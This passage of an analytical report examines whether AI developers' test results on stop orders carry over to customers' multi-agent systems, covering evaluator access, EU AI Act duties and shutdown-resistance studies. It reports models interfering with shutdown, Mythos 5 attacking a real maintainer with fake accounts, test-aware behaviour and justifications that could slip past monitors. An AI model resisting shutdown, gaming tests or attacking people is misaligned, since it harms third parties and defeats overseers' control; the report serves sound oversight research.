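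When a stop fails, the retailer would need to send the developer the time of the stop order, the actions that followed it and the relevant part of the queue log. The developer would compare these with its own logs. Schnurr notes that customers who reach a model over the internet typically can't see those logs. If the fault lay in the model, the developer would warn other customers with similar systems. Those customers would gain most from the report, while the retailer would get extra work and perhaps embarrassment, so such reports will probably be rare unless a contract or law requires them.

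### Why companies hold information back, and what Schnurr proposes

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input but aren't responsible for the contents. The paper deals with high-risk AI systems. An agent that buys garden chairs probably isn't one, but most of the obstacles the paper describes would arise in any chain of suppliers.

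Trade secrets are the most obvious of these obstacles. Suppliers may regard even performance figures as commercially sensitive, and attackers could exploit a list of weaknesses. Cost is another obstacle, especially for a supplier with thousands of customers. Broad or speculative questions could delay its answers to legitimate ones, and if the duty to answer looked open-ended, it might stop supplying high-risk uses. A small retailer also lacks the bargaining power to make a large developer accept its terms. Some companies have no contract with each other. A firm that builds on Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, has a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI, whose model Copilot uses.

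To address the secrecy problem, Schnurr proposes sharing more sensitive information through more restricted channels. A developer could publish general facts about each model version, share test procedures with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted private third party. For the purchasing agent, the developer might give the retailer its stop rates for each scaffold, and let a third party read the reasoning traces and confirm that the model showed few signs of recognising the tests. To limit the burden, a customer could ask only for what it needs to meet a specific legal duty, and for more about components that strongly affect the system's risk.

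Schnurr would also have information travel along the chain of existing contracts, so that each company deals only with its direct suppliers and customers. This is practical because builders would otherwise have to find and sign agreements with companies they may never have heard of. But it puts an intermediary between the people who see a failure and the people who can retrain the model. If the retailer had bought its agent from a software company, its report would go to that company first, and the company might prefer to fix the queue without telling the developer. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about these further links. He also expects voluntary cooperation to fail after a serious incident, when it matters most, and wants contracts to settle in advance what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide what a customer needs.

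Restricting the duty to companies with a direct contract also suits large suppliers, some of which contributed to the series. Schnurr limits this advantage by refusing to excuse a supplier that knew about a high-risk use and accepted it, regardless of its terms of service.

### Independent testers

An independent tester could see material that the developer won't show its customers, and could examine the retailer's system without a stake in the result. How much it would find depends on its access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access by what evaluators can do with a model, what they learn about it and how long they have. They combine these into three levels:

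| Level | Access to the model | Information about agents |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries, read the raw reasoning, switch off safety filters | System prompt, tools and permissions |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Also tool configurations and run-time settings |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal activity | Also the architecture of the scaffold |

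AL1 already includes the raw reasoning, where signs that the model has recognised a test are most likely to appear. At AL2, the output probabilities can give stronger statistical evidence from fewer trials, which might help with a fault that appears once in a thousand stop orders. Testers get the scaffold's architecture only at AL3, because developers treat it as valuable intellectual property. But the purchasing agent's scaffold belongs to the retailer, which can show it to anyone. A tester of the whole system would therefore need the developer's permission for access to the reasoning traces and a fixed model version, and the retailer's permission for access to the queue, the logs and a safe way to place test orders.

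Evaluators often have little time even to test the model alone. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can mostly run existing tests and find obvious faults. A test of how five agents respond to a stop order has to be built for the specific system, and a short deadline doesn't leave time for that.

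Independence also depends on who pays and who sets the terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer has invited or paid for them, so the developer controls what gets tested and what becomes public. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and disputes over publication have already arisen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review starts and suggests rotating evaluators so they don't grow too close to the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who controls computing power, data, funding and model access. It finds that Kenya contributed fraud and phishing tasks to a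 joint international test of agents but did not set the scoring. A tester who used the developer's servers and credits to examine the purchasing agent would be similarly dependent on the developer, even if the tester's staff were honest.

A common fund could separate the payer from the choice of tester, and Kalkar and colleagues discuss how one might collect and distribute money without burdening taxpayers. For customers' systems, though, the number of testers may be a bigger problem than their pay. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding should apply only to a defined system, version and setting, and should not carry over automatically to another customer. This is sensible, but it means that every retailer needs its own test. METR, a leading evaluator of AI agents, has about 30 staff, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. If two people spent 20 working days on each system, and everyone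 worked 220 days a year, an organisation of that size could test

30 × 220 / (2 × 20) = 165

systems a year. A software company with three hundred retailers as customers would occupy it for almost two years, by which time the model would have changed.

Independent testers therefore can't replace the retailer's own trials, but they could focus on where their access adds most. They could check the developer's claims about test recognition, examine a software company's product once before it reaches its three hundred customers, and test individual systems where a failed stop could do serious harm. Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers to reserve such tests for risky uses. The same model might need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They note that current plans for verification organisations focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced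 models and offer little help to businesses that build on those models.

### When each party relies on the other

Critics of shared duties object that each company may leave the testing to the other. For example, the developer might expect customers to test their own systems while the retailer expects the developer to have tested the model, so nobody checks whether the coordinating agent saves its own task.

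The temptation is a matter of money as well as misunderstanding. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that raises a product's safety from zero to s₀ and a specialist firm that then raises it to s₁. The two share revenue that grows with s₁, and each pays a cost that grows with the square of what it adds. As an illustration, let revenue be 4s₁, split evenly. The profits are

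developer: 2s₁ − s₀²

specialist: 2s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)².

With no regulation, each firm adds 1, so the product reaches a safety of 2 and each earns 3. If a regulator orders the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 1.8, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 1.8. The product is then less safe than it was without the rule, the developer's profit rises to 3.6, and the specialist's falls to 0.36. If the developer must also reach at least 1.2, the specialist again adds 1 and the product ends at 2.2.

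Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over their shares and find the same backfiring in a wide range of settings, along with cases where minimum standards for both firms leave both better off. Their model treats safety as a single quantity, so the specialist can make up for whatever the developer omits. The retailer can't, because it has no way to retrain the AI system, so a lazy developer could do more damage than their model predicts. The findings count against putting the whole duty on developers and support a separate minimum for each company rather than one joint duty.

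The usual reply to the objection is to name one owner for each test and write the name into the contract. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a matrix showing how involved each party is at each stage of a system's life. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that an agent isn't ready for use until every party has documented for the parties downstream its obligations and the limits of its power to intervene. Companies don't reliably assign responsibility clearly unprompted. Reed and colleagues report that when Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments by online platforms, it found that many had not clearly identified who was responsible for the process.

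An agreement for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Test | Owner | Evidence handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model obey stop orders in the middle of a long task, in several common scaffolds? | Developer | To the retailer: failure rate for each scaffold, number of trials, model version, prompts and tools |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Developer | To an independent tester: reasoning traces. To the retailer: the tester's conclusion |
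| Does the button halt all five agents and the queue during an order? | Retailer's engineers | To the purchasing staff: every action after the stop, with times |
| Does the coordinating agent put its own task back? | Retailer's engineers | To the developer: queue log and the agent's messages for each failure |
| Do reported cancellations match the suppliers' records? | Purchasing staff | To the engineers: mismatches and lost deposits. To the developer: false reports by an agent |

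The evidence column matters because an owner who has to hand over evidence can't easily skip the test. *AI-GRACE* (2026) takes a similar approach to a banking agent. It lists the tests to run before release, the controls to use during operation, and the evidence to keep. The controls include limits on retries and holds on payments, and either would have reduced the number of garden chairs.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not in itself make it responsible for layers it can't control. If it did, a developer could write "customer" in every row of the table, and a small retailer on standard terms would have little choice but to sign. Assigning tests by control and capability helps guard against such contracts, since a test that requires reasoning traces shouldn't be assigned to a company that never sees them. Even a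 retailer with no bargaining power can restrict the agent by keeping its spending limit low and having a buyer approve each order until the developer's evidence arrives.

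## How far a model's test results carry over to the systems built on it

A developer's test results help the retailer only if the model behaves roughly the same way in the purchasing agent. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much behaviour shifts with changes to the wording of an instruction, the software around the model, or what the agent has learned during a job. Their estimates differ, partly because they measured different things.

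### The shutdown experiments

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials testing whether thirteen language models would resist being shut down. The authors' organisation, Palisade Research, had first reported such resistance in September 2025. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, later published a participant's small replication, which explains the design. The model works at a command line in an isolated environment, where it must solve a short series of arithmetic problems and submit all the answers at the end. It requests the problems one at a time, and after a few it sees a warning that the next request will shut the machine down. If it makes that request, it cannot finish the task unless it interferes with the shutdown mechanism. A run counts as resistance only if the model actually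 interfered.

Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered with being shut down in some runs. Rates varied widely across the thirteen models, and the highest was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%), even though the prompt explicitly told the model not to interfere. Stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, but increased it in Grok 4.

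| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Runs with interference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Milder wording | 93% | Live Science |
| Grok 4 | Stricter wording, with priority over every other instruction | 97% | Live Science |
| o4-mini | Please allow shutdown, even with the task unfinished | 23.4% | Palisade, cited by BlueDot |
| o4-mini | The same, in the replication | about 15% | BlueDot |
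| o4-mini | Shutdown comes before every other goal | 0% | BlueDot |

Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The retailer's engineers would naturally put a standing rule about stop orders in the system prompt, so a developer that tested the same sentence in the user's message could report a better rate than the retailer would get. Newer models have since been released, and the pattern may have changed, but a test report that omits where the instruction was placed would still be hard to use.

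Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance. The original prompt included instructions to finish the arithmetic and to accept a shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. The researchers built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem. With an ordinary warning in the prompt, it complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence, it complied in every run, even when the prompt also said that a newer model would replace it, which is when a drive to survive ought to be strongest. It also complied every time when the shutdown order arrived after it had submitted its answers.

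The BlueDot participant tested the clarified wording on o4-mini in Palisade's environment, with 100 runs for each wording, and interference fell from about 15% to zero. The drop is clear, but a model that interfered in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no interference in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and they agreed that the models were largely trying to complete their task. But they disputed how general the remedy was, because the same instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard each side searched. They had found the resistance on roughly their second attempt.

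The argument over motives matters mainly to developers, who have to decide what to train. For the retailer, both sides' results support the conclusion that a sentence from the system builder can change the rate greatly, and that the direction of the change depends on the model. Wording that made o4-mini safe in one environment may not work for another model, and similar wording left Grok 4 slightly worse. The retailer's own prompt may well contain the same ambiguity, if one line tells the agent to complete every approved order and another tells it to stop on request. Adding a line about which comes first is easy, but the retailer has to run the system with that line in place to find out whether it works.

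### Changing the surroundings one piece at a time

The shutdown experiments used essentially one scenario. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments, with more than 600,000 samples. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In each environment, the model has an opportunity to do something its operators would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI.

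The experimenters switched 12 features of the environments on and off independently. Many of these are choices that a system builder makes, such as whether the system prompt states a goal, whether it encourages the agent to act independently or consult people, and whether it warns against actions that people would not approve of. They then fitted a regression in which p is the chance of an unsanctioned action, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, c₁ to c₁₂ are their fitted effects, and b is a baseline for the particular model and environment:

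p / (1 − p) = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)).

Each feature therefore multiplies the odds of failure. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a conflict between the agent's goal and its operators' each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Suppose a developer measures one failure in 1,000 without either feature, and a customer's system has both. If the effects multiply as the regression assumes, the customer can expect a little over two failures in 1,000. A failure rate of 20% would rise to 36%.

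Shifts of this size are fairly good news for people who want developers to do the testing, because a retailer that knew the developer's rate would at least have the right order of magnitude. However, the factors are averages over many models and environments, which can hide how a model like Grok 4 behaves, and none of the 11 environments involves pressing a stop button. The study is more useful for showing which choices deserve attention, and it found that instructions had effects as large as those of incentives. The balance between the two showed no overall trend as models became more capable, although the study found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict.

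Järviniemi and colleagues also explain why absolute rates from this kind of experiment are hard to carry over. Their first environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they adjusted them until some appeared. If a tester keeps changing a scenario until a model resists shutdown, the resulting rate describes a scenario selected for producing resistance. Removing any detail from it will probably lower the rate, even if that detail had nothing to do with shutdown. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues made their adjustments on randomly chosen configurations and models. A developer that publishes a single stop rate should ideally explain how it arrived at the scenario.

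### Changing the scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* comes closest to directly testing whether a model's results carry over, although it doesn't measure whether systems stop when told to. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting; a multi-agent arrangement; and map-reduce, which splits a task into pieces, gives them to workers and combines the answers. The study included 60,112 scored evaluations.

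ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points on average, within the two-point margin set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the workers answered an open-ended question instead. Even without a scaffold, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, though part of that change comes from differences in how the two formats are scored.

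An instruction to stop could be distorted in the same way. If the buyer types "stop all orders, including the ones you have already prepared", the coordinating agent might relay this to its sub-agents as "place no new orders". Each sub-agent would then obey the version it received, and the prepared orders would go out. A developer that tests one agent with the buyer's original sentence would miss this failure.

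The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so an average over six models is of little use to a retailer that has chosen one. This strengthens the suggestion that developers test their own model in several common scaffolds and report each result separately, because a scaffold that is harmless for one model may not be harmless for another.

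Across the whole study, the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Results therefore depend heavily on what a benchmark measures, which is a reason not to apply findings about bias or flattery to stop orders. So the low figure for scaffolds is not proof that they hardly matter when a system is told to stop.

Other studies cited in *Safety Under Scaffolding* found larger effects. One team searched automatically for safer multi-agent designs and improved measured safety by 79.4%. This shows how large a scaffold's effect can be, but it is weak evidence about typical scaffolds because the team was looking for ones that made a difference. Another team tested agents on 750 tasks for physical robots and similar systems, and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

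Some tests of whole agents have also produced null results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four models run as coding assistants. That is reassuring about coding assistants of that design, but good results, like bad ones, may not carry over to systems designed differently.

### Five agents and a queue

A developer usually measures one agent at a time, and the retailer runs five. Suppose that each agent obeys a stop order in 99.5% of trials and that their failures are independent. Then all five obey with probability

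0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975.

About one stop order in 40 would leave at least one agent running. Over 100 stop orders, the chance that this happens at least once is about 92%.

The failures may well not be independent, because all five agents run on the same model and could misread the same sentence in the same way. If they always failed together, all five would obey 99.5% of the time. Fewer stop commands would fail than if the failures were independent, but each failure would leave all five agents running, including the one that places orders. With independent failures, almost always only one agent would keep running, which does no harm if that agent only forecasts demand.

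As long as each agent still fails 0.5% of the time, at least one agent will fail on at most 2.5% of stop orders, even if no two ever fail on the same order. Dependence can therefore push the joint rate noticeably below 97.5% only if working together makes individual agents less obedient. This could happen by accident if an agent that missed the stop order sent new work to a sub-agent, which might then assume the stop was over. Agents might also disobey to protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. Keeping agents apart may not be simple, since OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated during a security evaluation in July 2026.

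A developer that reports 99.5% for one agent therefore can't tell the retailer whether to expect 99.5%, 97.5% or 90% from five agents working together. The retailer can get a rough estimate by pressing the button with all five connected.

Then there is the queue. Let m be the chance that all the agents obey, r the chance that the queue restarts a stopped order, and h the chance that a cut-off outside the model works, such as cancelling the supplier log-ins. If these are independent, the chance that the ordering really stops is

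S = h + (1 − h) · m · (1 − r).

The garden-chair system has no outside cut-off, so h = 0, and its queue always restarts interrupted work, so r = 1. S is then zero even when m is 100%, because the agent that picks up the restarted task never received the stop order. Pressing the button again only makes the queue start another copy.

If the engineers remove the restart rule, r falls to zero and S equals m. At that point the developer's figure matters a great deal. Now suppose that the engineers also add a cut-off that works 99% of the time. With m at 97.5%, S is about 99.98%, and if m fell to 50%, S would still be 99.5%. How much the retailer needs to know about the model thus depends on how the retailer has built the system. (The calculation covers only orders that need those log-ins, not any that an agent places by email.)

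### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had open internet access and some safety filters were off, conditions that UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models made 122 attempts, ten of which included unsanctioned actions. Nine of those ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by a real person uninvolved in the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

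Nobody had told the agent to stop, so the incident was not a failed shutdown. The follow-up work came closer to testing correction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's history up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. Agents on long jobs regularly condense their history into a summary, a step called compaction, and continue from the summary alone. The investigators edited the agent's summary, resumed the job in a simulator without internet access, and watched what the agent did next. This procedure closely resembles the shutdown test that John Wentworth proposed in 2023.

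The edits added evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, when the investigators asked Mythos 5 separately about an attack, it answered more than half the time that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when they let the job continue, it attacked in every sample they observed, even after 16 edits. When they then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the attack, the agent attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

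Facts that should have changed the agent's course seem not to have done so, while an explicit order mostly did. A buyer who tells the purchasing agent that the warehouse is full of garden chairs may get less of a response than one who types "stop". Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would usually put such an order in the system prompt or the user's message, so their result may not hold for ordinary instructions. It does expose the compaction step, a part of the scaffold that short tests never reach. An order that a buyer gives early in a long job stays in effect only if the summary produced by that step preserves it, and whoever writes the step decides what the summary should keep.

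Six of the seven models in this comparison, not just Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. Still, this is direct evidence on whether a model's answers carry over to its behaviour as an agent, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young left open. Unlike in the questionnaires they criticised, the question and the job here started from the same history, and the models' actions still didn't match their answers.

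The study also shows limits to one of the developer's advantages, its access to the reasoning trace. Models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because all the invalid arguments they found favoured carrying on. They add that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident inside the company, because the trace contained a justification. Someone reading a trace to find out why a purchasing agent ignored a stop order could be misled in the same way.

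The investigators built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason in its traces was practical obstacles. Reasons of this kind were also the most common when Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, while the remaining models' traces mainly contained reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A low or zero rate that depends on obstacles in the test environment may not hold in a system without them, so a developer that reports how often its model failed to stop should also report what prevented the failures.

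According to The Record, AISI said that its own evaluation design and configuration had enabled the original incident "to some degree." Anthropic likewise notes in its assessment that the safeguards it applies to its generally available models were off. None of the published rates covers one of those models as a customer would run it, with the safeguards on and inside the customer's own scaffold.

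### Models that suspect a test

Every result so far comes from a test, and models often notice when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness because they distort results in opposite directions. A model that recognises its surroundings as simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, since it reasons that nobody can be harmed. But if it recognises that its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use.

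In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's trace contained a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others, so the investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays. Mythos 5's trace mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the investigators asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The model may have had a suspicion that didn't appear in the trace, or the question may have prompted one. Either way, counting remarks in the trace is a rough way to measure awareness.

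Newer Anthropic models attacked far less but also showed much more awareness of alignment tests, so AISI would not confidently attribute their better behaviour to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

A little arithmetic shows how much could be at stake for stop orders. Suppose that a model always obeys when it recognises a test, that it recognises a share a of the developer's tests, and that it fails at rate f the rest of the time. The developer measures

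(1 − a) · f.

If the developer sees three failures in 3,000 trials, the measured failure rate is 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of those trials as tests, and all three failures came in the other 300, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is 1%. A retailer whose agents work all day with real invoices would see a rate much closer to 1%.

Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour, however. In Google DeepMind's version of the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. This possibility appeared in 89% of the runs where the prompt had warned of a possible shutdown and the model failed to comply at once. Here suspicion accompanied resistance, so a developer might have overestimated how often the model would ignore a genuine order.

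Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models also describe their setting as simulated in ordinary use. They therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. An agent that took the retailer's real suppliers to be simulated could treat the buyer's stop order as simulated too. The developer's laboratory tests, however realistic, would not show how often this happens in the warehouse.

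### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would run one fixed version of a model inside many scaffolds that businesses use. Testers would issue stop orders at random moments during realistic work, some directly from a person and others through another agent. They would record whether each agent tried to obey and, separately, whether the system stopped, so that a restart rule didn't count against the model. They would need to choose the scaffolds at random, because a collection of systems that had already caused trouble would exaggerate the differences between scaffolds, for the reason that *Propensity Inference* gives.

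*ClawSafety* (2026) uses this design on a small scale. It tests five models on OpenClaw, a scaffold for running agents, and then tests one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two other scaffolds, one of which adds network access controls and isolates the agent's files. Three scaffolds are enough to show that results can differ between scaffolds, but too few to estimate how much they would vary across hundreds of businesses.

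Suppose a model ignores one stop order in 1,000 in the developer's tests. If the rate in nearly all the businesses' systems fell between one in 2,000 and one in 500, the developer's figure would be good enough for most purposes. If the rates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a particular retailer could learn almost nothing from the figure. The wording experiments make the wider range seem more plausible, at least where builders write their prompts carelessly, but the average effects in *Propensity Inference* fit the narrower range better.

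An intermediate possibility is that failure rates change from scaffold to scaffold while the models' ranking stays much the same. A developer's tests could then help a retailer choose a model without predicting how often it would fail. Mythos 5 attacked more often than any other model across AISI's 100 scenarios, which mildly supports this possibility, but the results for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions under the same scaffold. Testers would need to repeat the experiment with at least a second model in the same scaffolds to distinguish these possibilities.

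Obtaining scaffolds to test may be harder than running the trials. A model developer can't trigger the stop controls in its customers' systems, and few retailers would lend a working purchasing system to an outsider. A software company with three hundred customers already has one scaffold running in many businesses, so it could start with the other half of the experiment, which keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. It could swap the model in a test copy, press stop, and count the orders that still go out.

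## How EU law divides the duties

EU law doesn't require the software company to run that experiment, or even to check that the stop button on a purchasing agent works. From December 2027, if the same company sold an agent that screens job applicants, it would have to test before the sale whether a person could stop it. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases duties more on a company's role and a system's purpose than on how much the system can do unsupervised.

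The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and rewrote what companies along the supply chain owe one another, but left the main rules on system testing, human oversight and deployers' conduct unchanged.

### What model developers must test and hand over

Article 53 of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to give system builders enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, how it can interact with outside software and the technical means needed to integrate it. The annex doesn't list test results, which belong in a second file that the developer must show to regulators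 on request. The retailer can therefore insist on a description of the model, but not on the rate at which the model ignored stop orders, unless the retailer can argue that this rate is one of the limitations it needs to understand. Developers that publish a model's weights under an open licence don't have to produce either file unless the model carries systemic risk.

Only developers of models with systemic risk must look for dangerous behaviour. The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the supply chain. These developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development,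 sale or use. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reprint of the text, sets out these duties in general terms and includes no specific test for stopping or correcting a model.

The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess loss of control, which it defines as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition refers to a model rather than an agent system. The Code also lists harmful resistance to goal modification and collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. Collusion could matter to a retailer whose five agents all run on one model.

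Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to evaluate a model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. They work out the expected use from the integrations they plan or are considering for the model. They must also take account of integrations they know of for similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of this one. A developer that knows many customers run several agents from one job queue should therefore test whether its model halts in that setup.

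The developer need not test the retailer's own queue if it doesn't know the queue exists, and the appendix does not specify how much effort a developer must make to find out. The retailer's prompts pass through the developer's servers and may well describe the queue. But a developer that has promised not to read its customers' prompts could fairly say it doesn't know what they contain.

The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, although it asks developers to take account of foreseeable system designs. A developer that adds a queue to its tests is therefore still testing the model, and if the model halts but the queue restarts the order, the developer has found nothing that the chapter requires it to fix. The scale of the harm also matters, because a model that ignores one stop instruction in a thousand might be within its developer's limits for systemic risk and still be a nuisance to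 a retailer that stops orders every day.

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. According to a recital of the Omnibus (an explanatory paragraph before the law's articles), codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which might treat scaffolds differently than the Code does.

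### What providers of high-risk systems must test

Suppose the retailer buys a hiring agent from the software company. Its coordinating agent passes applications to sub-agents that score them, write rejection letters and book interviews. A queue restarts any work that is interrupted. A recruiter notices that the hiring agent is scoring warehouse applicants against the criteria for an accountant. She presses stop, but the queue restarts the interrupted batch and another 200 people receive rejections.

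Employment is one of the areas in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system. A system in a listed area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only books interviews, but its provider must document that assessment and register the system. An agent that scores applicants doesn't qualify, because the Act always treats a system in a listed area as high-risk if it profiles people.

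Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies to the whole system, so the hiring agent fails if letters keep going out, even if its model accepted the instruction to stop. In a safe state, presumably, no applicant would hold a letter that contradicts the employer's records. The provider has to enable these forms of oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", which might excuse a program that only suggests scores to a recruiter, but it would be hard to excuse an agent that sends rejections by itself.

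The duty to test the button follows from Article 9, although that article never mentions one. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, and the testing must ensure that the system meets every requirement in the same section of the Act. Article 14 is in that section. The provider must also choose its metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, and the Act sets no figures. If the software company decided that it wanted 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of stop orders, it would need 299 trials without a failure:

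0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

A less careful company could choose a looser threshold, and no outsider would have to approve it before the sale. According to a recital of the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the software company would assess its hiring agent itself. The company must keep technical documentation that authorities can examine later, though small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

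The Act also allows the software company to test in real-world conditions before the sale, alone or in partnership with future customers. This could reduce the problem of agents behaving differently around dummy accounts. But the Act attaches safeguards to such trials, and an employer may be reluctant to test a stop button on real applicants.

The Act arguably encourages the restart rule. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and suggests technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A queue that resumes work after a network failure fits that description well. But Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact. The software company should therefore press the stop button while the queue is recovering a task, because separate tests of recovery and stopping could both pass and still miss the fault.

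Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or output by exploiting its weaknesses. If an applicant could halt the hiring agent by hiding the word "stop" in a CV, that would be such a weakness.

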